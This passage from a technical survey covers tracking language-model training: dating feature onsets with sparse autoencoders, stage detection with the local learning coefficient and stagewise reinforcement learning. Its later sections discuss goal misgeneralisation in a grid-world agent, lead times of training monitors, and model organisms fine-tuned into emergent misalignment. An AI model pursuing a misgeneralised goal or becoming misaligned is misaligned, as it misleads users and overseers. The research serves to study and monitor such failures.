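| The same with the feature deleted | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Answers entirely correct | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 3% | 24% | 59% |

Suppose a researcher counts the feature as detected once its strength reaches 0.20, as affecting outputs once deleting it lowers the probability by 0.10, and the behaviour as present once the score reaches 20%. The onsets are then steps 2,000, 4,000 and 5,000 respectively. All three are correct, but someone comparing two runs dated by different measures could see a delay that isn't there. Changing the cut-offs also changes the dates, and requiring a score of 50% would move the last onset to step 6,000. The gap between checkpoints limits how exact each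 date can be.

### Detecting features with a dictionary from the finished model

The simplest way to date many features at once is to train one dictionary at the end of the run and apply it to every earlier checkpoint. Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025) did this with 25 checkpoints of Pythia-12B in *The Birth of Knowledge*. They represented each of 26,074 exam questions from the benchmarks MMLU and MMLU-Pro by the activation at its last token. The dictionary had only 512 features, one of which was active for each question, which suited their interest in broad subjects such as physics or history.

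Fewer than 3% of the features were active during the first 1,000 steps. The active share rose 19.4 percentage points at step 5,000 and 17.5 points between steps 10,000 and 20,000. It fell 31.8 points by step 30,000, rose 55.9 points by step 40,000, and ended above 99%. Some features for physics, mathematics, economics, law and philosophy were active from the first steps, while those for history, biology, chemistry and business were inactive until about step 10,000.

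These dates show when the final model's dictionary could detect the features, which may be older. Because feature directions rotate during training, a history feature could have existed at step 5,000 along a direction that this dictionary doesn't contain. Sawmya and colleagues suggest that the dip after step 20,000 reflects either a reorganisation of features or a period of less effective training. A temporary rotation away from the final directions would produce the same dip. The method also can't detect features that disappeared before the end of the run, and it can only be used once the run has finished.

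### Births, deaths and lineages

Training a separate dictionary at each checkpoint avoids these problems, but features must again be matched across checkpoints. In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on four layers of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M at steps 0, 1,000, 10,000, 40,000, 80,000, 120,000 and 143,000. Each SAE kept the 32 strongest features per token, and its dictionary had 64 times as many entries as the activation vector has dimensions (49,152 entries for the smaller model).

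They matched features by firing pattern. They ran every dictionary on the same 20,000 tokens of held-out text and counted a feature as alive if it fired on at least 0.5% of them, or 100 tokens. For each pair of consecutive checkpoints, they then compared every earlier feature *u* with every later feature *v* by the correlation of their strengths *a* across the tokens *s*:

$$r(u,v) = \frac{\sum_s \big(a_u(s)-\bar a_u\big)\big(a_v(s)-\bar a_v\big)}{\sqrt{\sum_s \big(a_u(s)-\bar a_u\big)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_s \big(a_v(s)-\bar a_v\big)^2}}$$

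The researchers used a standard algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation, then discarded any pair with *r* below 0.5. A birth is a live feature with no partner at the previous checkpoint. A death is a feature that has no partner at the next checkpoint and is no longer alive there. A lineage is the unbroken chain of pairs that follows a birth.

With a cut-off of 0.5, the method can record a new feature when the model may only have refined an old one. If a rare feature stops firing on some of its tokens and keeps the same strength on the rest, the correlation between its old and new patterns is roughly the square root of the share of tokens it keeps. A feature that keeps half its tokens has *r* ≈ 0.71 and continues its lineage, but one that keeps a fifth has *r* ≈ 0.45 and is recorded as new. Splits also produce new features, because pairing is one-to-one.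 If a feature for "bank" splits into one for river banks and one for investment banks, only one of them can inherit the lineage, and the other counts as new.

### What the life histories showed

Stecher and colleagues report that features appeared, disappeared and reorganised about 40 times faster per step in the first 1,000 steps, roughly the first 1% of training, than afterwards. They had no checkpoint between steps 0 and 1,000, so they can't tell when in that period the changes happened.

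Some of the fall in the birth rate could come from the spacing of the checkpoints. If every comparison produced the same number of false births, the rate per step would fall ninefold from the first gap to the second, because the second gap is nine times as long. But the spacing can't explain all of it. Stecher and colleagues also counted births by the number of tokens on which each new feature fired. For Pythia-160M, this total fell from about 1,288,000 in the first 1,000 steps to 154,000 in the next 9,000 and 91,000 in the remaining 133,000, even though each period was longer than the last.

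The researchers called a feature a persistent carrier if its lineage was stable at four or more of the six checkpoints after step 0. Only 51 features qualified in the smaller model, 73% of which were present by step 1,000, and only 49 in the larger, 59% of which were present by then. The researchers argue that stricter definitions strengthen the case for early formation, because all 37 features present at every one of the six checkpoints in Pythia-160M had formed by step 1,000. This had to be true, since step 1,000 is the first of those checkpoints. Even the looser four-checkpoint definition excludes any feature that appeared after step 40,000.

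It is also questionable whether the persistent features first appeared at step 1,000. About 35% of them in Pythia-160M, and 31% in Pythia-410M, were already weakly active at step 0, before any training. They fired on between 0.1% and 1% of tokens, a range that includes the 0.5% cut-off for counting a feature as alive. For these features, early training amplified a pattern that the random weights already produced.

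To test whether the persistent features matter, Stecher and colleagues removed all of them at once across the four layers of the finished model and measured the rise in loss. They compared this with removing similar numbers of two other kinds of feature: non-persistent broad features from the same layers, and narrow features matched by layer and firing rate. A rise in loss of 0.90 nats means that the geometric mean probability of the correct next token falls by a factor of about 2.5.

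| Features removed | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent | +0.90 | +0.52 |
| Broad but not persistent | +0.57 | +0.14 |
| Narrow | −0.01 | +0.24 |

Removing persistent features did the most damage in both models, which is reasonable evidence that the category identifies features the model uses. The effect of persistence itself is less certain in the smaller model, because the 95% intervals for persistent features (0.51 to 1.26) and broad features that didn't persist (0.27 to 0.90) overlap. In the larger model, removing narrow features did more damage than removing broad ones that hadn't persisted, so breadth alone doesn't predict importance.

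Most of the important features were also ones a person would not notice in a log. In Pythia-160M, the researchers divided the 51 features by how confidently a language model could label them. Removing only the 19 with poor labels, mostly features for broken characters and fragments at the edges of tokens, raised the loss by 0.91 nats, although the interval ran from 0.06 to 2.55. Removing the 32 readable ones together changed the loss by 0.001.

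Stecher and colleagues also tried to predict persistence from each feature's firing at step 1,000. Given one future persistent feature and one other feature, their predictor ranked the persistent one higher 80% of the time in Pythia-160M and 83% in Pythia-410M (an AUC of 0.80 and 0.83). Persistent features are so rare, however, that most of the predictor's top choices in the smaller model were wrong. Only 37 of that model's 3,198 live features at step 1,000 were future persistent ones, and the predictor's top 37 choices included four of them, which is nine times better than chance.

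The number of live features can drop sharply because the SAE fails, even if the model hasn't lost those features. In layer 11 of Pythia-160M, the number of live features dropped from 612 to 39 between steps 80,000 and 120,000, while the model's loss kept falling smoothly. By step 143,000, replacing the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction hurt predictions more than replacing them with their average. Stecher and colleagues found that the activations had collapsed into a small number of dimensions, which their SAE couldn't divide into separate features, and ten times as much SAE training barely helped. The activations had changed, but this doesn't show that the model had lost hundreds of features.

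### Births caused by the random seed

A feature can also seem new only because the dictionaries were trained from different random seeds. To measure how often this is likely to happen, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, changing only the random initialisation. For each feature, they calculated the share of the other dictionaries that contained a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. They called a feature stable if this share was at least 95% and unstable if it was at most 5%. About 52% of features were stable and 10% unstable, and the average share was about 75%.

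If we labelled one of these dictionaries "before" and another "after", about a quarter of the features in the second would have no match in the first and would count as new, even though the model hadn't changed. In a dictionary of 16,384 entries, that is around 4,000 features wrongly counted as new.

Instability can be worse in Pythia. In three layers of a Pythia-160M model, 6% to 14% of features were unstable when the SAEs had 16,384 dictionary entries, and the share in one of those layers reached 47% with 65,536 entries. Training the SAEs for longer helps only up to a point. In the GPT-2 setting, about 8% of features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

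It is hard to say how much this affects the life histories. The dictionaries that Stecher and colleagues used for Pythia-160M were nearly as large as the worst case and were trained on far fewer tokens, about 256,000 at their main settings (4,000 steps of 64 tokens each), compared with a billion in the main experiments by Gerasimov and colleagues. But Stecher and colleagues counted only features that fired on at least 0.5% of tokens, and unstable features tend to be rare, firing on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. The false birth rate among the features they counted may therefore be well below a quarter.

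Rarity also complicates Stecher and colleagues' finding that broad features survive. In Pythia-160M, 43% of the features with the most varied firing at step 1,000 lasted to the end, against 0.6% of those with the least varied. The model may well keep broad features for longer, but dictionaries may also find frequent features more reliably, which would produce the same pattern. When the researchers repeated their analysis from other random initialisations, the number of persistent features varied by no more than 12%. This supports the totals, but doesn't confirm when any particular feature first appeared.

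A readable description isn't enough to count a feature as new either. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, almost none of the features were reproducible, but automatic descriptions of them could still score well. The wording of a description can still help flag unstable features. OpenAI's GPT-5 could tell stable from unstable features 88% of the time from their descriptions alone, because unstable ones more often concern spellings, such as words that begin with "Tro".

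When it is unclear whether a feature is new, researchers can train more dictionaries at the checkpoints before and after it seems to appear. The extra dictionaries at the later checkpoint show how reliably SAEs find the feature once it exists. If each finds it with probability *p*, and the feature would have been equally easy to find at the earlier checkpoint, the chance that *n* independent dictionaries there would all miss it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For *p* = 0.75, the chance that three dictionaries would all miss it is less than 2%. For *p* = 0.05, it would take 59 dictionaries to bring that chance below 5%, so this check is impractical for unstable features.

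A linear probe is the better test in that case. The researcher trains it on the earlier checkpoint's activations to predict the tokens on which the later feature fires. If it succeeds about as well as a probe on the later checkpoint, the information was already there and the birth is probably false. Training the same probe on the untrained model's activations shows how much of its success comes from merely recognising tokens. The researcher can also compare dictionaries trained on the *same* checkpoint with different seeds to estimate the rate of false births under the chosen matching rule.

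Developers could also make the dictionary more stable. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates and built a new dictionary from those that recurred most often. After brief further training, the new dictionary reconstructed activations nearly as well as an ordinary SAE and contained far fewer unstable features. They tested the method on a finished model, so it is still unknown whether it would reduce false births across checkpoints.

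### All-or-nothing scores

Even a real onset can look more sudden than it was. The debate about this began with comparisons between models of different sizes. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not predict it. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many such jumps came from the choice of metric.

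In the invented example, the probability of a correct token rises from 0.30 to 0.50 between steps 1,000 and 4,000, but the score barely moves because all five tokens have to be right. The score then climbs from 3% to 59% over the next 2,000 steps. Longer answers make the effect stronger. With 20 tokens, the score would still be 0.3% at step 5,000 and would reach 12% at step 6,000. Mixing questions of different difficulty can also create an apparent threshold (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026).

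*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) explains that Schaeffer and colleagues were challenging the claim that abilities emerge unpredictably, not the use of exact-match scores as such. They argued that if a smoother metric makes an ability predictable, it was never emergent in the sense that Wei and colleagues intended. They also accepted that some real discontinuities might exist, according to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), which reports abrupt changes in several continuous measures of a small model's text during training.

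Other replies tested the argument by changing the metric. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) rescored training checkpoints on two multiple-choice benchmarks using the probability of the correct answer and the Brier score, the squared error of the predicted probabilities. Performance still began to improve once the pretraining loss fell below a certain level. The result is less clear for the Brier score, which had also been improving before that point. A model can improve its Brier score by guessing less confidently, so the earlier improvement needn't mean it had learned any answers.

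*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models that differed only in their random seed. On sums longer than those in training, their results fell into two groups, one good and one bad. The paper then replaced exact match, an all-or-nothing score, with the loss on the worst token in the answer, which varies continuously but still reflects the need to get every token right. The two groups remained, so exact match couldn't be the only cause of the split.

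Schaeffer and colleagues were right about some of the reported jumps, but not all. A smooth average also doesn't prove that learning was gradual. Barez and colleagues describe POLCA, a method that groups training examples by how their individual losses change. It identified concepts that a model learned abruptly with no visible event in the overall loss curve.

The same criticism applies to the births of features. The thresholds of firing on 0.5% of tokens and a correlation of 0.5 are all-or-nothing tests of quantities that can change smoothly. A feature that fires on 99 of the 20,000 tokens at one checkpoint and 101 at the next changes from absent to alive. A count of births therefore can't show that features form suddenly unless the underlying frequencies and correlations also jump.

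### What a log entry should state

Another person can check a log entry reading "new feature at step *N*" only if it includes the last checkpoint without the feature, the first checkpoint with it, and the layer and text used. The entry should give the measure of presence and its value on both sides of the cut-off, since a change from 0.49% to 0.51% of tokens is very different from a change from 0% to 5%. It also needs the matching rule, the best match at the earlier checkpoint, the size and training of the dictionaries, how well they reconstruct the activations, and the results with other seeds. A dictionary that tracks tens of thousands of features will produce some false births under almost any rule, so the entry should also include the rate of false births found by comparing seeds at a single checkpoint.

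An invented entry for a run in progress might read:

> This layer 8 feature was found at step 12,000 but not at step 11,000. It fires on 0.9% of 1 million held-out tokens, mainly closing quotation marks. All five dictionaries trained at step 12,000 with different seeds contain it. Its highest correlation with any feature in the five dictionaries from step 11,000 is 0.22, below the 0.5 cut-off for a match. Each dictionary has 32,768 entries and was trained on 500 million tokens, and the variance explained is 88% at both steps. Among features this common, 3% have no match between seeds at the same checkpoint. A probe for the same tokens finds 91% of them at step 12,000, 38% at step 11,000 and 35% at step 0, with the same false-alarm rate at each step. Deleting the feature raises the loss on the following token by 0.04 nats, while deleting random features of equal frequency raises it by less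 than 0.01 nats. No later checkpoint was used.

The last sentence shows whether someone could have written the entry during the run or needed hindsight. The deletion result supports a claim that the feature affects outputs at step 12,000, but a claim that it changed a behaviour would need a separate entry with its own test, continuous score and onset.

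## Developmental stages and the local learning coefficient

To log features one at a time, researchers first have to find and match each one. Some researchers in developmental interpretability instead look for stages in the whole model's training. They claim that training passes through a small number of distinct stages, and that measurements can locate the boundaries between them even when nobody knows in advance what the model is learning. If they are right, a developer could follow a single curve and save detailed tests for checkpoints near a boundary.

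### The induction-head transition

The founding example is a change early in language model pretraining. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 models through training and found this change in every model with more than one layer.

The change involves attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. An induction head works with a head in an earlier layer to continue repeated patterns. Suppose a text contains "Marie Curie" and later "Marie" again. The earlier-layer head adds information about the previous token to each token's activations, so the activations at "Curie" record that "Marie" came before it. At the second "Marie", the induction head uses this information to attend to "Curie" and raise its probability as the next token. This mechanism works for any pair of tokens, so Olsson and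 colleagues identified induction heads by testing models on repeated sequences of random tokens.

They also measured in-context learning, meaning how much the earlier part of a text helps the model predict the later part. Their score is the average loss on the 500th token minus the average loss on the 50th, so a more negative score means the model benefits more from context. During one short period of training, this score improved sharply, induction heads formed, and a small bump appeared in the training loss. Barez and colleagues put the period at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. According to Kendiukhov, the benefit from context was less than 0.15 nats before the change and about 0.4 nats after, across model sizes. One-layer models, which have no earlier layer for an induction head to work with, showed no bump.

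Olsson and colleagues then altered the architecture so that the attention calculation supplied information about the previous token. One-layer models could now form the circuit and acquired the in-context learning they had lacked, while deeper models went through the transition earlier. Removing induction heads from small trained models also greatly reduced in-context learning. These results are strong causal evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning in small models, but the evidence for large models is mainly correlational.

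Two of the three measurements required the researchers to already know about induction heads and in-context learning. The training loss requires no such knowledge, but Barez and colleagues point out that most transitions are too small to show up in it. Researchers hope to detect more of them with the local learning coefficient (LLC).

### What the coefficient measures

If a model has a single weight *w* and its loss is *w*², the loss stays within a small amount ε of its minimum when *w* is between −√ε and √ε, a range of width 2ε^(1/2). If the loss is *w*⁴, the width is 2ε^(1/4). The LLC, written λ, is the exponent of ε in the width, so it is 1/2 for *w*² and 1/4 for *w*⁴. When ε falls from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁸, the first range shrinks a hundredfold, from 0.02 to 0.0002, and the second only tenfold, from 0.2 to 0.02.

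With many weights, the range becomes a volume. *V*(ε) is the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum, and as ε approaches zero,

$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}\,\Big(\log \frac{1}{\epsilon}\Big)^{m-1}$$

Here *c* is a constant and *m* is a second geometric quantity, the multiplicity. In simple cases *m* is 1 and the logarithm disappears.

If each weight contributes a separate term to the loss, the exponents add. A loss of *w*₁² + *w*₂⁴ + *w*₃⁴ has a coefficient of 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1, and a weight that has no effect on the loss contributes nothing. A model with *d* weights that all behave like *w*² has a coefficient of *d*/2. The LLC therefore resembles a count of the parameters the model effectively uses, and a lower value means a more degenerate loss surface and a simpler model. Halving the permitted excess loss ε divides the volume by about 2^λ,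 so specifying the weights takes about λ more bits.

It is misleading to picture this as the flatness of a valley, as people often do. A loss of 100*w*² has a much steeper valley than *w*², but its coefficient is still 1/2, because the permitted range is ten times narrower but shrinks at the same rate. The older way to measure flatness uses the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The Hessian can't distinguish *w*⁴ from a weight with no effect, because the second derivative at *w* = 0 is zero for both.

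The reason to expect stages comes from singular learning theory, Sumio Watanabe's statistical theory of models such as neural networks, in which different weights can produce the same function. The theory describes an idealised Bayesian learner, which spreads its belief over all possible weights and updates it with each example. After *n* examples, this learner favours the region of weights with the lowest free energy, which is approximately

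$$F \approx n\,\ell + \lambda \log n$$

where ℓ is the region's loss. Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.50 and a coefficient of 10, and a complex one has a loss of 0.49 and a coefficient of 30. The complex solution saves 0.01*n* on the first term and costs an extra 20 log *n* on the second. The saving exceeds the cost only after about 20,000 examples, and then the learner switches from one solution to the other quite abruptly. Ordinary training moves a single set of weights downhill and is not Bayesian, so the theory provides a motive for looking for stages in real runs but doesn't prove that they exist.

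### Estimating the coefficient from samples

Nobody can calculate the volume directly for a real model. Researchers instead sample weights near a checkpoint and measure how much worse the loss gets. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, use this estimator:

$$\hat\lambda(w^*) = n\beta\,\Big[\mathbb{E}\big[\ell_n(w)\big] - \ell_n(w^*)\Big], \qquad p(w) \propto \exp\Big\{-n\beta\,\ell_n(w) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\|w-w^*\|^2\Big\}$$

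The checkpoint's weights are *w*\*, and ℓₙ is the average loss on *n* examples. The expectation 𝔼 is an average over weights *w* drawn from the distribution *p*(*w*) on the right. A higher inverse temperature β, which is multiplied by *n*, makes weights with a high loss less likely to be sampled. A higher localisation strength γ keeps the samples closer to *w*\*. When the loss surface is more degenerate, more nearby weights have a low loss, so the estimate is lower.

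The formula gives the correct coefficient for both toy losses. With γ = 0, the average loss of the samples is 1/(2*n*β) for *w*² and 1/(4*n*β) for *w*⁴. Multiplying by *n*β gives 1/2 and 1/4, respectively.

Researchers draw the samples with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which starts at *w*\* and takes many small steps. Each step moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss on a batch of data, pulls them back towards *w*\*, and adds random noise. Hoogland and colleagues ran 20 independent chains of 200 steps at each checkpoint of their main language model and averaged the losses along the way.

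Several settings need calibrating:

- *The product nβ.* *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) describes the trade-off. A larger value keeps the samples closer to the checkpoint and reduces bias, but makes the estimates noisier. If the value is too small, the samples may cross into a different valley. The theoretical default is *n*/log *n*, which forces very small steps on a large dataset, so Hoogland and colleagues used *m*/log *m* instead, where *m* is the number of examples in a batch.
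- *The step size.* If the steps are too small, the estimate doesn't settle before the chain ends. If they are too large, it diverges.
- *The localisation strength γ.* If it is too weak, the chain escapes to weights with a lower loss than the checkpoint's own, which lowers the estimate and can even make it negative.

The sampler may diverge at earlier checkpoints even with settings that work at the end of training, so Hoogland and colleagues also tested their settings on some earlier checkpoints. They reused the same batches and random noise at every checkpoint, which made the curve smoother without changing its overall shape. Later work, including *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025), uses a version of the sampler that adapts the step size to each weight.

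A strong pull towards the checkpoint can also distort the estimate. When γ is large compared with the steepness of the surface, the estimate depends on that steepness, although the true coefficient doesn't. In the toy example, the estimate for a loss of *aw*² is *an*β/(2*an*β + γ). If γ is twice *n*β, a loss of *w*² gives 0.25, which is the correct value for *w*⁴, while 100*w*² gives 0.495.

### Stages in two small transformers

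Hoogland and colleagues tracked the estimate through the training of two models. One was a language model with about 3 million parameters and two layers of attention heads, trained on part of the Pile. The other had about 50,000 parameters and learned to predict the next output in synthetic sequences, each containing pairs of inputs and outputs that follow a hidden linear rule.

They defined a developmental stage as the period between two plateaus, points where the LLC curve briefly stops rising or falling. To find the plateaus, they smoothed the curve and calculated its slope against the logarithm of the training step, since changes slow down as training goes on. A plateau is a point where the slope is zero, or where it comes closest to zero and is within a set tolerance of it. The result depends on the spacing of the checkpoints, the amount of smoothing, the tolerance and the use of a logarithmic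 scale. Once these are fixed, a program can find the stages without human judgement.

In the language model, the procedure found five stages. The researchers then searched for changes in behaviour and internal structure that coincided with them:

| Stage | Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0 to 900 | Predictions came close to the frequencies with which one token follows another |
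| LM2 | 900 to 6,500 | The model began to use token positions and learned common sequences of three and four tokens |
| LM3 | 6,500 to 8,500 | Previous-token heads formed |
| LM4 | 8,500 to 17,000 | Induction heads formed and in-context learning improved |
| LM5 | 17,000 onwards | The researchers found no significant change |

Some of the stages closely match changes in the model's behaviour. The gap between the model's predictions and the token-pair frequencies was smallest near the boundary between LM1 and LM2. Deleting the model's positional information barely changed the loss before that boundary but increased it afterwards. The later stages reproduce the induction-head transition and divide it into two steps. During LM2, the heads that would later form the induction circuit began to read from and write to shared directions, before the researchers could measure any change in the heads'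 attention patterns or the model's outputs.

The boundaries between the language model's stages are hard to see in its loss. In the regression model's loss, the first two boundaries are visible but the third is not. The regression model ignored the examples in its context for the first 1,000 steps and predicted zero, the best guess without them. Between steps 1,000 and 40,000 it learned to use the examples. Over the next two stages, which ran to step 126,000 and then to step 320,000, it kept improving on typical sequences but became worse on sequences with unusually large inputs. At the same time, many of the weights in its final normalisation layer fell to zero, and the LLC also fell. This is the study's most interesting result for monitoring, because the model became less robust while its average performance improved. The fifth stage again had no matching change.

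The stages reappeared when the researchers repeated the training with other random seeds. All five language-model runs passed through LM1 to LM4, although the procedure split LM5 further in three of them. All five regression runs showed the same five stages. Two standard Hessian measures, however, revealed only one of the four boundaries between the regression model's stages.

The evidence that the stages correspond to real changes is weaker than the evidence that they recur. The researchers knew where the boundaries were when they looked for matching changes, and with enough metrics, some will change near any boundary. A stronger test would choose the metrics in advance and count how many changes fall inside a stage instead of at its edge. The Bayesian argument also doesn't explain why the coefficient fell during LM3 and during the two stages in which the regression model became fragile,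 since it describes moves to solutions with a lower loss and a higher coefficient. Hoogland and colleagues call a full account of these stages an open problem.

### The coefficient of a single attention head

A coefficient for the whole model does not show which part changed. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, restricted the sampling to one head's weights and held all other weights fixed. The result measures how much information that head's weights hold about the training data.

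Wang and colleagues applied this to every head in the same kind of two-layer language model. The heads' curves were similar at first and then diverged. They clustered the curves by shape, without using any information about what the heads do, and the clusters matched the types of head they had identified separately. One cluster contained the induction heads, for example, and others contained heads that had memorised multigrams, which are common sequences of tokens that may have gaps between them. In the second layer, heads that follow a simple rule, such as induction or matching brackets, had lower coefficients than heads that had memorised many multigrams.

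Researchers can vary the data used to measure the coefficient, as well as the weights. At the end of training, the model's two induction heads had nearly identical coefficients on ordinary text, but one had a clearly higher coefficient on computer code. Wang and colleagues predicted that this head had partly specialised in code. They tested this with a different method, deleting each head in turn and looking at the passages where the model's predictions worsened most. For the head they thought had specialised in code, these passages contained more punctuation and other syntax, which supported their prediction.

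They also used it to investigate LM3, the short stage in which the whole model's coefficient fell. They measured each head's coefficient on data generated by a one-layer transformer, which contains only patterns simple enough for such a model to learn. Early in training, these values were similar to those on ordinary text, but around LM3 the two began to diverge, as if the heads were replacing simple patterns with more complex ones. Using this result and other tests, they found a previously unknown circuit in which heads in both layers jointly predict multigrams.

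Wang and colleagues think that if one head's estimated coefficient is higher than another's, its true coefficient is probably higher too. They don't claim that the values themselves are accurate, because nobody knows the true coefficient of a transformer.

### Stages in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the data depends on the model, so the original theory doesn't apply directly. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, replaced the loss with regret, the gap between the best possible average reward and the reward the model earns. To use attempts recorded from earlier versions of the model, they weighted each one by its probability under the current model divided by its probability under the version that made it. They proved that a free-energy formula of the same form then holds, provided no attempt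 can earn more than the best average reward available from its starting point. This condition is met, for example, when every action has a fixed outcome and the model is capable of the best strategy.

Their experiment used a toy environment, a grid of 11 by 11 open cells surrounded by walls. A network controls a mouse that earns a reward for reaching a piece of cheese, and earns more for getting there sooner. In some episodes the cheese is in a random cell, and in the rest it is in the top-left corner. In runs with two transitions, the network's strategy passed through three phases:

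1. The mouse moved up or left with equal probability, wherever it was.
2. It headed for the top-left corner, and passed through the cheese if the cheese was on the way.
3. It went straight to the cheese.

The strategy stayed roughly constant for long periods and then changed quickly. Elliott and colleagues varied the share of episodes with randomly placed cheese and how much the reward depended on speed. They tested 12 combinations, with 14 or 15 random seeds each. The number of phases depended on these settings. When later rewards counted for almost as much as early ones, the second phase started later, and in two combinations it never appeared.

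The researchers estimated the coefficient for 25 models trained with the settings most likely to produce both transitions. The mean was 28 (standard deviation 6) in the first phase, 126 (47) in the second and 329 (85) in the third. In a representative run, the coefficient jumped each time the regret dropped, as the theory predicts. The environment has only 14,520 possible states, so they could calculate the regret exactly and check the strategy in every state, which is not possible for a language model.

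The second phase is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which a model learns a goal that happens to coincide with the intended one in much of its training. If the representative run had stopped at its 2,000th checkpoint, the mouse would have been seeking the corner and not the cheese. Elliott and colleagues suggest that training can favour such a strategy because it is simpler. In the Bayesian theory, a simpler but worse strategy wins as long as

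$$\lambda_{\text{better}} - \lambda_{\text{simpler}} > \frac{n}{\log n}\,\big(G_{\text{simpler}} - G_{\text{better}}\big)$$

where *G* is the regret and *n* the number of attempts. They conclude that a model may behave badly late in training because a simple strategy is still winning, even if a better one exists. Whether this explains real training runs depends on how closely gradient-based training resembles the Bayesian learner, which they acknowledge is unproven.

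The experiment also shows why a rise in the coefficient is a poor warning sign. The largest jump, from 126 to 329, came when the mouse stopped seeking the corner and began to pursue the intended goal, so a developer who treated jumps as warnings would have flagged an improvement. The coefficient can also change without a matching change in behaviour. Later in the third phase, it gradually fell in every run although the strategy hardly changed.

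### Using stage boundaries for monitoring

A boundary gives a developer a reason to examine the checkpoints on either side more closely, though other tests have to show what changed and whether the change is harmful. In the regression model, the boundary at step 40,000 would have shown when to run extra tests, but someone still had to think of trying unusually large inputs to discover the loss of robustness. Refined coefficients can narrow the search to particular heads or kinds of text. Researchers can then delete components, train probes or compare features.

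In a live run, a developer would also detect the boundary late. A peak or trough is recognisable only once the curve has turned, and Hoogland and colleagues smoothed each curve using checkpoints from before and after each point. Barez and colleagues describe the evidence for the LLC as largely retrospective, since researchers have matched boundaries to known events only after training.

Some changes may not produce a boundary between stages. Hoogland and colleagues expect only large changes, such as the start of in-context learning, to appear as separate stages. A sudden change in behaviour can also come from gradual changes inside the model. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), a small model first guessed between the two labels in its context, and its accuracy jumped to 99.99% as induction circuits formed. Barez and colleagues note that in controlled settings like this,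 many heads develop induction behaviour gradually, and their combined effect produces the jump. For monitoring, the greater concern is a harmful habit that affects few training tokens, because it would hardly alter the average loss and a coefficient based on that loss might not reflect it. Calculating the coefficient on text chosen to bring out the habit could help, but the developer would then have to guess what to look for, which the method was supposed to avoid.

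LLC estimates made during training also have an uncertain theoretical basis, because the LLC is defined only at a minimum of the loss and a model in mid-training is almost never at one. Sampling might just find the downhill directions that training was about to take. Hoogland and colleagues report that with a strong enough pull towards the checkpoint, the estimates were stable throughout their runs, and that earlier work on small autoencoders found the same. They don't know why this works. The stability is reassuring, but a strong pull also makes the estimate depend on steepness, so the curve may partly reflect ordinary curvature. The regression model provides some evidence against this, because its coefficient and Hessian measures moved in opposite directions for part of the run.

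Other sampling choices matter less. In the regression model, batch size hardly affected the estimates, and neither did dataset size once the dataset was large enough. But only the order of the values is reliable, so a developer couldn't take a threshold from one model and apply it to another.

The models in all these experiments were very small. By late 2026, researchers had applied the LLC and related methods to Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and to a reward model of 9 billion, according to *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026). But these methods can be applied to a large model without tracking it through training, and the work that the paper credits with finding learning stages used small transformers. The 3-million-parameter language model therefore remains the clearest case of stages in text prediction,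 and it is about 2,000 times smaller than the largest of those Pythia models. The paper also reports that, at the larger scale, researchers lacked an independently identified mechanism to check the estimates against, a reference for how far the samples may move from the original weights, and a demonstration that the estimate differs from the Fisher information, an established measure of how sensitive a model's predictions are to its weights.

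## Whether internal signals change before behaviour does

Stage boundaries give developers no advance warning, but a monitor built for one known danger might. Its lead time is the number of training steps between its alert and the behavioural change it should predict:

$$\text{lead time} = T_{\text{danger}} - T_{\text{alert}}$$

The lead time is *T*(danger) minus *T*(alert), where *T*(danger) is the first checkpoint at which the model's measured rate of harmful answers exceeds a chosen limit, and *T*(alert) is the first at which the monitor raises an alert. If the alert comes at step 40 and the rate of harmful answers passes the limit at step 60, the lead time is 20 steps. A late alert has a negative lead time. When checkpoints are ten steps apart, measured lead times can only be multiples of ten. A developer can lengthen the lead time by making the monitor more sensitive, so a lead time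 means little without the monitor's false positive rate.

A monitor whose signal changes only when behaviour does can still be useful, because it takes less compute than testing behaviour. A behavioural test involves generating many answers and having another model grade them, while reading activations takes only one pass of some prompts through the model. A developer could run the monitor at every checkpoint and test behaviour only after an alert. They would then learn of a problem at about the checkpoint where it began instead of at the end of the run, although the harmful behaviour would already be present.

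The most direct evidence on lead times comes from experiments that deliberately cause emergent misalignment through supervised fine-tuning.

### Persona vectors and an abrupt transition

These experiments need small models that reliably become misaligned but still write sensible text. Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced such models with three new datasets in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Their models gave misaligned answers 40% of the time and coherent ones 99% of the time, compared with 6% and 69% for earlier small models. The effect appeared in a model with only 0.5 billion parameters, and even with a rank-1 LoRA adapter, where *B* has one column and *A* has one row. Such an adapter can only add a multiple of a single direction to a layer's output.

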